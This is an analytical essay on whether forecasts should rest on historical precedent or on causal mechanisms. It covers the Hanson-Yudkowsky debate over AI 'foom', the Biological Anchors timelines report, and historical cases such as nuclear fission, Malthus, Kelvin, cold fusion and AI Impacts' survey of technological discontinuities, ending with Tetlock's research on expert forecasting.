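Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and that the researchers then become programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers now think twice as fast, so they get through the next 18 months of work in 9 months. The doubling after that takes 4.5 months, and so on. The total is

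18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 18 / (1 − 1/2) = 36 months,

by which time the computers would be infinitely fast.

The same idea can be written as an equation. Let t be calendar time and y the amount of time the researchers have experienced. In suitable units, computers reach speed e^y after y units of research. Since the researchers run at the speed of the computers,

dy/dt = e^y.

Rearranging gives e^(−y) dy = dt, and integrating both sides gives

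y = −ln(c − t), so that dy/dt = 1/(c − t).

The constant c depends on the starting point. The speed 1/(c − t) grows without limit as t approaches c, whereas an ordinary exponential curve is finite at every date. With the figures above, c is about 26 months, rather than 36, because the researchers now benefit from each small improvement at once, without waiting for a full doubling.

Yudkowsky did not believe such figures. Real chips would run into physical limits, and he doubted that growth would follow this curve even before then. Some research also has to wait for equipment, however fast the researchers think. He expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips.

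He believed that progress would speed up. The doubling time would stay at 18 months only if chips became harder to improve at exactly the rate at which the AI researchers got faster. The difficulty could not always have risen that steeply, because human engineers thinking at a constant speed would then have been unable to keep up exponential progress. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if it began to do so just as AI took over the research. In his extreme case, a mind running a million times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and it seemed absurd to him that such minds would still need 18 months to design the next chip.

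A commenter on *The Weak Inside View* objected that engineers already relied more on computers to design each new generation of chips, yet the doubling time had not shrunk. Yudkowsky notes that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours into successive chips. So the steady trend came from growing effort, which the example leaves out.

Suppose that each doubling of computer speed takes r times as much research as the one before. If the researchers themselves run on the computers, their speed also doubles each time, so each doubling takes r/2 times as long as the last.

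| Growth in research needed per doubling (r) | Successive doubling times in months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18, 9, 4.5, … | Infinite speed after 36 months |
| 1.5 | 18, 13.5, 10.1, … | Infinite speed after 72 months |
| 2 | 18, 18, 18, … | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 | 18, 27, 40.5, … | Growth slows down |

In every row, progress is faster than the same number of human researchers could manage, so Yudkowsky's qualitative claim holds. The explosion requires r to be less than 2. He reports that computing power doubled in less time than Intel's investment did, which suggests that r was less than 2, provided that doubling researchers' speed helps at least as much as doubling their number. But the calculation includes only the time spent thinking. If half of each 18 months goes to building and testing the chips, faster thinking can't bring the doubling time below nine months. The argument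 for some acceleration is therefore strong, but whether it extends to an explosion depends on how much of the work can speed up.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky also complained that people who took the outside view of advanced AI could not agree on what to compare it with. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and Hanson chose the farming and industrial revolutions. A participant in an online discussion chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, said they had a 0 percent success rate, and accused anyone who disagreed of taking the inside view. Yudkowsky took this "reference class tennis" as a sign that advanced AI was less like the past cases than they were like each other.

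People can find different trends even in a single set of data. Hanson used the economic historian Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output to argue that output doubled steadily every 900 years, then suddenly began doubling every 15. *Hyperbolic growth* also uses DeLong's estimates, but lists doublings that took 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100 and 40, and eventually 15. That looks more like one long acceleration than a series of separate modes. The doublings since 1975 have taken 20 years or more, so the latest figures alone would suggest neither a further acceleration nor a jump. Choosing among these readings requires some view about what drives growth.

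Yudkowsky also thought that people who relied on a single reference class gave more precise answers than the evidence allowed. His example, taken from Hanson's 1998 work, was a doubling time of between a month and a year. Hanson's later range, a week to a month, also seems too precise. Suppose that the speed-ups at each transition are independent draws from the same unknown distribution. Each of three such draws is equally likely to be the middle one, so the third speed-up has only a one-in-three chance of falling between the first two. Hanson was less certain than these ranges suggest. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series did not continue, someone who was evidently Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

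People can come up with competing causal models as easily as competing reference classes, which was Hanson's worry from the start. Yudkowsky admits that people find different models obvious and that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. But he argues that people can at least look for evidence of a proposed cause, whereas two people with different reference classes have nothing further to discuss. He overstates the contrast, because people who defend a reference class also argue about causes.

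Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute over emulations shows how hard that argument can be. Hanson modelled an economy that grows by copying human-level minds. Yudkowsky replied that the forecast was too low because it left out the faster, larger and better-designed minds that investors would also pay for. Hanson answered that a model has to leave out important factors, and that omitting one does not mean considering it negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this but still thought the omissions biased the result in a predictable direction. He was right about the factors he listed, but a model can also leave out obstacles, such as slow experiments, which would make its forecast too high.

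In 2021, Kokotajlo reported in *Taboo "Outside View"* that people were using "outside view" for extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He thought people were giving the other methods credit that reference classes had earned in forecasting research. So he proposed dropping "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method used. One reviewer replied that the distinction had often helped him and that asking people what they meant would be enough. Kokotajlo called this sensible but kept to his proposal.

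Kurzweil extended a trend, and Hanson drew an analogy from two or three transitions. Kokotajlo describes analogy as similar to a reference class but with lower standards. Kahneman, by contrast, used a true reference class when he asked how other textbook teams had fared. The research showing that people do better with reference classes therefore lends little support to Kurzweil's chart or Hanson's growth modes.

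### How the predictions turned out

No AI has yet gone "foom", and the world economy does not double every month. But Hanson and Yudkowsky also made many smaller predictions. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared these with events up to 2023 and gave Hanson a slight lead overall.

Hanson did best on how the AI industry would develop. Yudkowsky looked at the incompatible designs of 2008 and expected improvements to one AI to be of little use to another. Hanson expected the designs to converge, because new technologies usually start in many forms and then settle on a few. Most leading systems now use one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text.

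He was also closer on computing power. Yudkowsky thought algorithms mattered much more, and that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's. But the current wave of AI began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose makers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. For the rest of that decade, the computation that developers used to train leading systems doubled about every six months.

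Yudkowsky judged particular technologies better than Hanson did. Hanson saw promise in Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering millions of facts by hand. Yudkowsky proposed testing Cyc by replacing all the English words in its database with random strings and seeing what the program could still do. He expected the test to show that it contained almost no knowledge of the real world. Today's leading AI systems don't use Cyc. Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before brain emulation, which in 2023 looked as distant as it had in 2008.

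The evidence is mixed on how much AI would need the knowledge that people have accumulated. AlphaGo Zero learned in 2017 to play Go better than any human without studying human games, which supports Yudkowsky's view that AI would need little of it. Hanson's view that AI would need a lot is supported by language models, which learn from a large share of everything people have written.

This record doesn't favour trends over causes as clearly as the score suggests. Hanson's successes came from generalisations about how technologies standardise and spread, not from his growth modes. Economists had seen these generalisations hold in many industries and could explain them. Yudkowsky's mistake about computing power did come from a causal model, but he had based the model partly on the evolution of humans from apes, where he credited better mental algorithms more than bigger brains. He was generalising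 from one transition in the distant past, using an idea he had not tested on anything closer. That supports Hanson's advice to test new ideas on familiar cases first, but it does not count against causal reasoning that has passed such tests.

A more recent example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*. Kokotajlo had found people describing its forecast as both an outside view and an inside view. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and extended several trends to see when developers would have that much. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), this now looks about twenty years too late, although the trends in spending and the price of computing continued much as she expected.

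Cotra's main error was to assume that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent. This and some smaller errors led her to forecast that the effective computation available for training would grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, a difference that compounds to more than 200-fold over five years. She had relied mainly on measurements from an image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easiest gains, while the harder tasks at the frontier left more room for improvement. Extending the trend failed because she took its slope from the wrong kind of task, another instance of the reference class problem.

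Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's forecast, arguing that some new approach to AI would make her calculations irrelevant. No such approach had appeared by February 2026, and progress had remained smooth enough to measure in her terms. But he also argued that AGI would come before the 2050s in either case, because researchers would find a better approach if the existing one was too slow. That conclusion has held up well, and he was closer than Cotra on the timing, although the existing approach turned out to be fast enough without the new one he expected. Detailed stories about the future can also succeed. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), the interviewer found Kokotajlo's year-by-year forecast from 2021 "frighteningly accurate".

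Even people who prefer to extend trends need to know something about causes to decide where a trend line must bend. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that models can now complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day, and that many experts had lengthened their forecasts shortly before progress sped up. It also reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised rate of 8,400 percent. At that rate, the company's revenue would soon exceed the size of the world economy. We can tell that growth must slow before then because revenue comes from customers, who have only so much to spend.

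The smoothness of AI progress since 2012 cannot settle the original dispute, because human researchers did nearly all the work for most of that time, and Yudkowsky did not object to extending a trend while its cause stayed the same. His argument concerns what happens when AI takes over the research. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this had barely begun to affect progress by early 2026. AI has done a growing share of the work since then. The trends that held up best for Cotra therefore come from a period when both methods would have given roughly the same answer.

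## Have forecasts from precedent missed new mechanisms before?

Older cases are a better test of the argument from mechanisms than recent AI progress, because we know how they ended. People who distrust precedent often cite nuclear energy, Malthus's theory of population and Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth, although the lesson usually drawn from Kelvin is mistaken.

### Nuclear energy

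On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told the British Association that hopes of getting power from splitting atoms were moonshine. The Ashburton Guardian, a New Zealand newspaper, reported his verdict two days later in *Splitting the Atom* (1933).

Rutherford knew that the nucleus held an enormous amount of energy. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. His remark was about the method physicists were using at the time, firing protons at atoms with an accelerator. A proton that entered a lithium nucleus released far more energy than it had carried. But protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so almost every proton missed, and the accelerator used much more energy than the few hits released.

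Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in The Times and soon thought of a way around the problem. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron a year earlier. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. Szilard reasoned that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction would set off others and nobody would need an accelerator. He applied for a patent on the idea in 1934.

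As in Fermi's reactor, the chain grows only if k, the average number of new reactions that each reaction causes, is above one. One reaction leads to k reactions in the next generation, k² in the one after, and kⁿ after n generations. If k is 2, the 80th generation contains 2⁸⁰ reactions, or about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, each generation lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 80 take less than a millionth of a second.

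The value of k depends on how much material there is, because some neutrons escape through the surface. A lump twice as wide has eight times as many nuclei but only four times the surface, so a smaller share of the neutrons gets out. Experimenters can therefore work with small amounts for years and see nothing alarming, then add more of the same material and start a chain reaction.

People could not have foreseen this from earlier explosives, which release energy by rearranging atoms' electrons and leave the nuclei unchanged. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of each. That number rose from about 0.5 to 2 over a thousand years, then jumped to about 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons in 1945. Fire also keeps itself going, but it spreads by heat, and no ordinary fire is hot enough to make nuclei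 react. Chemists had studied chain reactions in the 1920s, including some in which one reactive molecule produced several more, so the general form of Szilard's idea was familiar. But chemistry could not show whether a nucleus would give off more neutrons than it absorbed.

Szilard did not know of an element that would do so. He spent years looking, and in December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty that he no longer saw a reason to maintain the patent it was keeping secret. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split into two large pieces, a process they called fission. By the spring of 1939, physicists in Paris and New York had found that fission releases more than one neutron on average. Fermi's team started its reactor in December 1942, nine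 years after Rutherford's speech.

Scientists could have discovered nuclear fission sooner. Fermi had split uranium in Rome in 1934 without realising it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large fragments, but neither she nor anyone else tested the idea.

The case fits the argument from mechanisms well, though Rutherford was reasoning about causes rather than making a crude comparison with dynamite. His account of proton beams is still correct, but he wrongly generalised from the nuclear reactions he knew to all possible ones. By asking what kind of reaction would defeat Rutherford's reasoning, Szilard recognised a possibility that Rutherford had missed. Even so, a listener in 1933 had good reason to think that Szilard's element probably did not exist, though not that it was impossible. Szilard's first five years of searching would have strengthened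 the listener's doubts.

### Malthus and the end of his pattern

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Thomas Robert Malthus observed that North America's population had been doubling every 25 years, and thought that food production could at best grow by the same fixed amount every 25 years. At these rates, after 225 years an unchecked population would have grown 512-fold and food production only tenfold. Since people cannot outgrow their food supply, he concluded that hunger, disease and delayed marriage would always limit population, and that most people would stay poor.

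The theory describes most of the farming era well. When a better plough or a new crop raised output, parents could feed more children. The extra people shared the same land, so each additional worker added less to the harvest, and income per person fell back. Conversely, English labourers' wages bought far more in the century after the Black Death because there were fewer labourers, and bought less again as the population recovered.

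A simple model shows how the pattern could hold for so long and then break. Let income per person be

y = A × (L/N)^a,

where A is the level of technology, L the amount of land, N the number of people, and a a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much crowding reduces output. Suppose the population grows at the rate b(y − s), where s is the income at which births just balance deaths. If technology improves once, income rises above s and the population grows until income is back at s. With a = 1/2, a doubling of A eventually produces four times as many people, none of them richer than before.

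If technology instead improves steadily at a rate g, income settles at

y = s + g/(ab).

In Hanson's farming era, world output doubled about every 900 years, growing less than 0.1 percent a year. With g that small, income stayed close to s. The industrial revolution raised g greatly, but under the formula, this alone would have led only to a higher income plateau and a fast-growing population. Income could keep rising because b also fell. From about the 1870s, British couples had fewer children even as they grew richer, and the same happened in other industrial countries. Great Britain's population grew from about 10.5 million in 1801 to about 37 million in 1901, and the average worker was much better off in 1901.

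Whether this counts as a new mechanism depends partly on the definition, since people had always invented things but the pace changed. The fall in births is a clearer case because it reversed the link between income and family size on which the theory depended. Coal also mattered because it supplied heat that would otherwise have required huge areas of woodland.

Malthus could have foreseen some of this. By 1798, James Watt's steam engines had been on sale for about twenty years, though they were still a small part of the economy. The Marquis de Condorcet, one of the writers Malthus set out to refute, had predicted that farmers would get much more from the same land and that people would choose to have fewer children. But Condorcet also expected human life to lengthen without definite limit, so a reader at the time could not easily tell which of his predictions to believe. Malthus had a long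 record of past cases and a causal explanation that fit it, so his error suggests that understanding the old mechanism is not enough to predict whether a new one will appear.

### Kelvin's mistake about the Earth

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated the age of the Earth from the rate at which it loses heat. Miners knew that rock gets hotter with depth. Kelvin assumed that the planet had begun as uniformly hot molten rock, that it was now solid and rigid throughout, and that heat could leave only by conduction. The cooled outer layer would then thicken over time, and the temperature would rise less steeply with depth. If T is the initial temperature relative to the surface, κ is how readily heat spreads through rock, and G is the rise in temperature per unit of depth today, the age is

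t = T² / (πκG²).

With T = 3,900°C, G = 36°C per kilometre and κ = 37 square metres a year, this gives about 100 million years. Because the measurements were uncertain, Kelvin gave a range of 24 million to 400 million years, and he later settled on about 20 million. The Earth is actually about 4.5 billion years old.

The usual explanation is that Kelvin did not know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. Rutherford helped to spread this explanation in a 1904 lecture that the elderly Kelvin attended. Rutherford recalled that Kelvin's limit had depended on nobody discovering a new source of heat, and presented radium as that source. On this account, Kelvin is a perfect example of someone who was wrong because of a new mechanism.

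The geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter found in American Scientist (2007) that the story is wrong. Radioactivity supplies about half the heat now leaving the Earth, but its sources are spread throughout a mantle 2,900 kilometres thick. In 100 million years, conduction can bring up heat only from the outermost 100 kilometres, which contain about 5 percent of the mantle's volume. If Kelvin had included radioactivity in his calculation, he would have got almost the same answer.

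Kelvin's former assistant John Perry had found the real error before anyone knew of radioactive heat. He tried to persuade Kelvin privately in 1894 and published his objection in Nature in 1895. Perry suggested that the Earth's interior could flow, carrying heat up to a thin solid outer layer much faster than conduction would. That layer would then stay thin, and the steep rise in temperature with depth near the surface would last far longer.

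By a rough calculation, a well-mixed planet of radius R under a lid of thickness h loses a fraction 3κ/(Rh) of its interior heat each year, where κ is the lid's thermal diffusivity. For the Earth and a lid 50 kilometres thick, that is about one part in 2.9 billion. Starting from Kelvin's 3,900°C, the planet would take roughly 2.2 billion years to reach the temperature gradient he used. Perry likewise found that the measurements allowed an age of two or three billion years.

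Kelvin had evidence for a rigid interior, because the tides showed that at least the outer 1,500 kilometres of the mantle were as stiff as steel. Perry replied that rock could be stiff over a day and still flow over millions of years. He compared it to cobbler's wax because Kelvin liked to demonstrate that bullets sink and corks rise through a layer of this seemingly solid wax within a year. Kelvin still did not see that the rock in the mantle could flow in the same way.

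Kelvin's mistake about the Earth was therefore to rule out an ordinary process in rock, the same upward flow of heat that occurs in a saucepan of water. The famous explanation, that he missed an undiscovered source of heat, does apply to his other calculation, in which he found that the Sun could not have shone for more than 100 million years. He had assumed that its energy came from gravity, but it comes from nuclear fusion. The two results agreed only by coincidence, since their errors were unrelated, but American Scientist suggests that the agreement made him more confident in both.

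Kelvin's case is a reason for caution about forecasts from mechanisms as much as forecasts from precedent. His model was precise but left out an ordinary process. The geologists he opposed did no better. Many believed the Earth's age was unlimited, and one told him he would readily accept 10 billion years. The case also shows how easily people attribute a surprise to a new mechanism when the cause was more ordinary, so lists of famous surprises probably credit new mechanisms too often.

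### Mechanisms that did not deliver

People who announce a new mechanism can be wrong too. In March 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of American academics, writers and activists, warned President Johnson that computers and self-regulating machines had begun a new era of production. It expected this "cybernation" to bring almost unlimited output and less and less need for human labour. The committee wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income, because it believed jobs could no longer distribute what the machines produced.

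The committee pointed to output per hour, which had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the historical average. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent, and the committee estimated that more than 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count. It attributed both the productivity growth and the lack of work to machines whose abilities were rising faster than those of many workers.

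Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, whose members included the economist Robert Solow and the union leader Walter Reuther. In its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission agreed that progress had sped up. Output per hour had grown by about 3.2 percent a year since 1947, compared with 2 percent in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War. But it found no sharp break and did not expect one in the next decade.

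They explained the unemployment by weak demand. Unemployment falls only if output grows faster than the labour force and output per hour combined, after allowing for any fall in working hours. Output had grown by 2.4 percent a year from 1953 to 1960, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points a year would have kept unemployment from rising. Growth then picked up, helped by a tax cut in 1964, and unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent by the month the commission reported. The committee had blamed a new mechanism for something that an old one could explain, which is the opposite of Kelvin's supposed mistake. This episode doesn't show how automation affects employment over longer periods.

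The commission was confident about the next decade because studies of past inventions suggested that a major discovery took about 14 years to reach commercial use and perhaps another five to affect the economy much. Anything that would matter by 1976 should therefore already be on sale or close to it. Although this is an argument from precedent, the commission could use it to work out where to look for a new mechanism, and did not extend it to the more distant future.

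Cold fusion failed more clearly. On 23 March 1989, chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. Their claim that the reaction gave out more energy than it consumed startled other scientists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cold Fusion Dispute Boils; Panelists Ridicule Claims*. The stakes were high because a nuclear reaction releases one to ten million times as much energy as a chemical one, according to *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (Greco, 2021).

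Those figures also provide a test of the fusion claim. When two nuclei of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, fuse, they usually react in one of two ways, about equally often. One releases 3.27 million electronvolts of energy and a neutron, and the other releases 4.03 million and no neutron. A watt of fusion power therefore requires about 1.7 trillion fusions a second and should produce almost a trillion neutrons a second. Anyone working beside the apparatus would have received a fatal dose of radiation. Pons and Fleischmann were well, so their account needed a second new mechanism to explain the missing neutrons.

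Researchers at Los Alamos, MIT, Caltech and hundreds of other places soon tried to replicate the cold fusion experiment and failed, AIP's magazine Physics Today reported that December. By July, a US government panel had called the evidence "not persuasive", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*. By contrast, several laboratories had confirmed fission within weeks fifty years before.

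*Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) reports that a large Google-funded programme to retest the claim found no sign of the effect. The same team later fired a beam of deuterium at palladium and found that using an electric current to load the metal with deuterium modestly raised the rate of fusion. Ball, in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*, says the result vindicated their decision to look again, but the apparatus still used vastly more energy than the fusion released. Feldman (2026), in *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils*, covers another experiment suggesting that surrounding metal affects how deuterium fuses. None of this is the source of power that Pons and Fleischmann announced, and Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) describes a thriving field of research that won't solve the energy crisis.

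Self-replicating nanomachines are harder to classify. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one would become about 69 billion in ten hours. Drexler warned that runaway machines could consume the living world, a danger later called "grey goo". The chemist Richard Smalley replied that the machines could not work as described, because their manipulators would be too bulky and would stick to the atoms they were meant to place.

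No one has built a replicator like the one Drexler described forty years ago. His arithmetic is the same as that of a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each unit produces more than one successor before it stops working. Fermi could measure this quantity as his team assembled the reactor, but Drexler had no device to measure, although he could point to bacteria as evidence that self-replication is possible. By 2004 he was arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming replicators. The alarm was false as a forecast for the following few decades, but no experiment has refuted it the way critics' experiments refuted Pons and Fleischmann's claim of cold fusion.

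### How often do trends jump?

These cases are all famous, so we can't use them to estimate how often surprises occur. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to find out by collecting long data series on past technologies. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), the group asked for suggestions of inventions that might have caused sudden progress, offered to pay for good ones, and looked for relevant measurements. It ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

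They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new invention now takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, or a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one large jump, and 12 had one that was also robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps.

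| Event | Trend | Years ahead of trend | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Unclear; the first colossal stone building in Egypt |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | An ambitious engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | About 2,100 | Electric signals in place of ships |
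| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | About 1,300 | A lasting replacement for the first cable, which had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | About 230 | German demand for a weapon to frighten Paris |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About 350 | Aeroplanes' range became long enough |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design and a busy crossing |
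| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives by weight | About 7,000 | Fission |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | Rockets' range became long enough |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | A new class of materials |

A new mechanism produced about six of the ten jumps, counting the telegraph twice. In the others, people seem mainly to have built something bigger than before. The Great Eastern, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years.

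Even the six differ in how surprising they should have been. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cover the distance, so the first one to cross was bound to beat the record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted this. A forecaster who extended only the record for Atlantic crossings would have missed it. In such cases, the new mechanism was already in use and had its own trend.

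Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. Physicists thought their 1957 theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero). In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and the following year a related one did so above 90 kelvin. Here the best available theory of the mechanism gave too low a forecast, as extending the trend would have.

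Many new mechanisms produced no jump. Penicillin killed the bacteria that cause syphilis, but American deaths from syphilis were already falling before it came into wide use, and Grace found no break in the trend. After the printing press was introduced, the number of books produced in western Europe began doubling every 43 years instead of every 104, but AI Impacts could not find a clear jump at the time. Nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper, even though they greatly increased the explosive power of a single bomb. A new mechanism may therefore break one trend and leave a closely related one unchanged.

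On average, each trend that AI Impacts (2019) studied had a large, robust jump in about 0.1 percent of years. At that rate, a given trend has about a 3 percent chance of such a jump over thirty years, and perhaps a 2 percent chance of one caused by a new mechanism. AI Impacts treats its figures as something like an upper limit, because the researchers were looking for jumps and their selection is probably heavily skewed towards trends with jumps. But several trends go back thousands of years, with little early data, and most of the jumps came after 1800, so the rate for modern technologies could be higher than the average.

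In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere used a less selective sample, 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. After reading about each one, he judged that 12 had gone through a big discontinuity. Guessing that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, he estimated that about 8 percent of technologies have a large, robust jump at some point. For those that do, he put the chance at roughly 1 percent a year, so the overall rate again comes to about 0.1 percent a year. This agreement depends on his guess of a third, so it should count for less. One commenter noted that some entries, such as robotics, cover many technologies, which makes a jump somewhere in the category more likely.

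At these rates, jumps are rare in any one trend but not across many trends. If 38 independent trends each jump once in a thousand years, one of them will jump about every 26 years. A forecaster who predicts that a particular trend will continue will therefore usually be right, but a prediction that no trend will break in the next fifty years will probably be wrong. Jumps also often come with a lasting change of pace. In 15 of the 38 trends the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After a jump, faster progress is therefore a better forecast than a return to the old rate.

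The survey doesn't list predictions, so it can't show that relying on precedent leads people to expect too little change. Most of its trends also concern features of objects, such as the size of ships. These features jumped far more often than measures closer to what people wanted, so the survey's rates of jumps may be too high for outcomes such as wages or life expectancy.

Another commenter on Sempere's post thought the whole exercise missed the point, because a few specialists may watch a technology improve smoothly for years while everyone else encounters it all at once. Europeans could follow the gradual growth of their ships, but this didn't help the Aztecs. Smooth progress is therefore reassuring only to people who are watching it and have time to respond.

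For AI, Sempere raised his estimate of the chance of a large, robust jump from about 8 percent to 30 percent. If one is coming, he puts the chance of it happening in any given year at perhaps 2 percent. He admits that he did not raise the estimate in a principled way, and notes that the historical rates may apply only while humans are doing the research.

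## Do historians miss new mechanisms more than others do?

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether historians' forecasts about technology are less accurate than those of economists, engineers or investors. The closest evidence comes from research on political forecasting and on how governments use history.

### Which experts forecast badly

Between 1984 and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists, for about 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. According to Collins, a typical question in *Expert Political Judgment* offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock then checked whether events rated at 70 percent happened about 70 percent of the time, and whether experts gave higher ratings to events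 that happened than to those that didn't.

Tetlock reports in *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* that the experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and were usually less accurate than simple rules that extended existing patterns. In his 2005 book on the project, he compared economists, political scientists, journalists and historians and found almost no difference in accuracy. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether historians miss new mechanisms more than others do, and the result doesn't support that claim. But his questions were about things like elections and economic growth, so historians could still do worse at predicting inventions.

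How the experts thought did matter. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and qualify them. Hedgehogs forecast worse, especially over the long term and in their own fields. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock says that knowledge made hedgehogs worse because they used it selectively to justify more extreme predictions.

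Hedgehogs were also slow to change their minds. When events surprised them, they made about 19 percent of the revision that probability theory called for, while foxes made about 59 percent, according to Collins's longer review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. If the evidence should have moved someone from 80 percent confidence to 30, a typical fox would have ended up near 50 and a typical hedgehog near 70.

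A historian who believes that every technology repeats the last one and a futurist who believes that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle are both what Tetlock calls hedgehogs. LeCompte, reviewing Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* for an investment site, says that hedgehogs predicted too much change. If so, the most overconfident experts in Tetlock's study made the opposite mistake from historians, who supposedly predict too little.

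Tetlock told WNYC that hedgehogs nonetheless account for a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted predictions. Winston Churchill warned about Nazi Germany from 1933, when more sophisticated politicians disagreed with him. People remember less well that he also fought self-government for India and once compared Gandhi to Hitler. A list of people who correctly foresaw a new mechanism would probably include many who predicted new mechanisms everywhere, so it would make their way of thinking look more reliable than it is.

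Most of Tetlock's questions covered only a few years. For *Long range subjective probability*, he and his colleagues went back to forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that nobody could fully score until 2022. They chose national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons because these change slowly and have known antecedents, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance. The argument from mechanisms concerns causes without antecedents, so even this unusually long study has little bearing on it. The simple rules that beat Tetlock's experts show that precedent works well while the old causes are still operating.

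### How leaders choose their precedents

In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) uses interviews with officials and declassified documents to study how American leaders decided to fight in Vietnam. He argues that leaders use analogies to judge how much is at stake, whether acting is right and whether it will work, not merely to defend decisions they have already made. Three analogies mattered most in 1965: the Korean War; the 1938 Munich agreement, in which Britain accepted Hitler's demands on Czechoslovakia; and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954.

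Drawing on research in psychology, Khong explained that leaders often choose precedents badly because they pick ones that resemble the new situation on the surface. Hornstein (2021) quotes Khong on this in *Afghanistanization* to explain why the Obama administration compared Afghanistan with Vietnam. Hornstein also describes two common interpretations of the Vietnam analogy, which lead to different advice about what to do, so even officials who agreed on the precedent had to decide what it meant.

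President Lyndon Johnson's notes show the danger of historical analogy. While deciding whether to send troops to Vietnam, he wrote, "To give in = another Munich," as Khong (2021) recounts in *Beware of Munich*. His friend Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly warned him that Vietnam was not another Munich, but Johnson ignored him. Khong adds that the usual lesson of Munich assumes a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler in 1938, which nobody can check.

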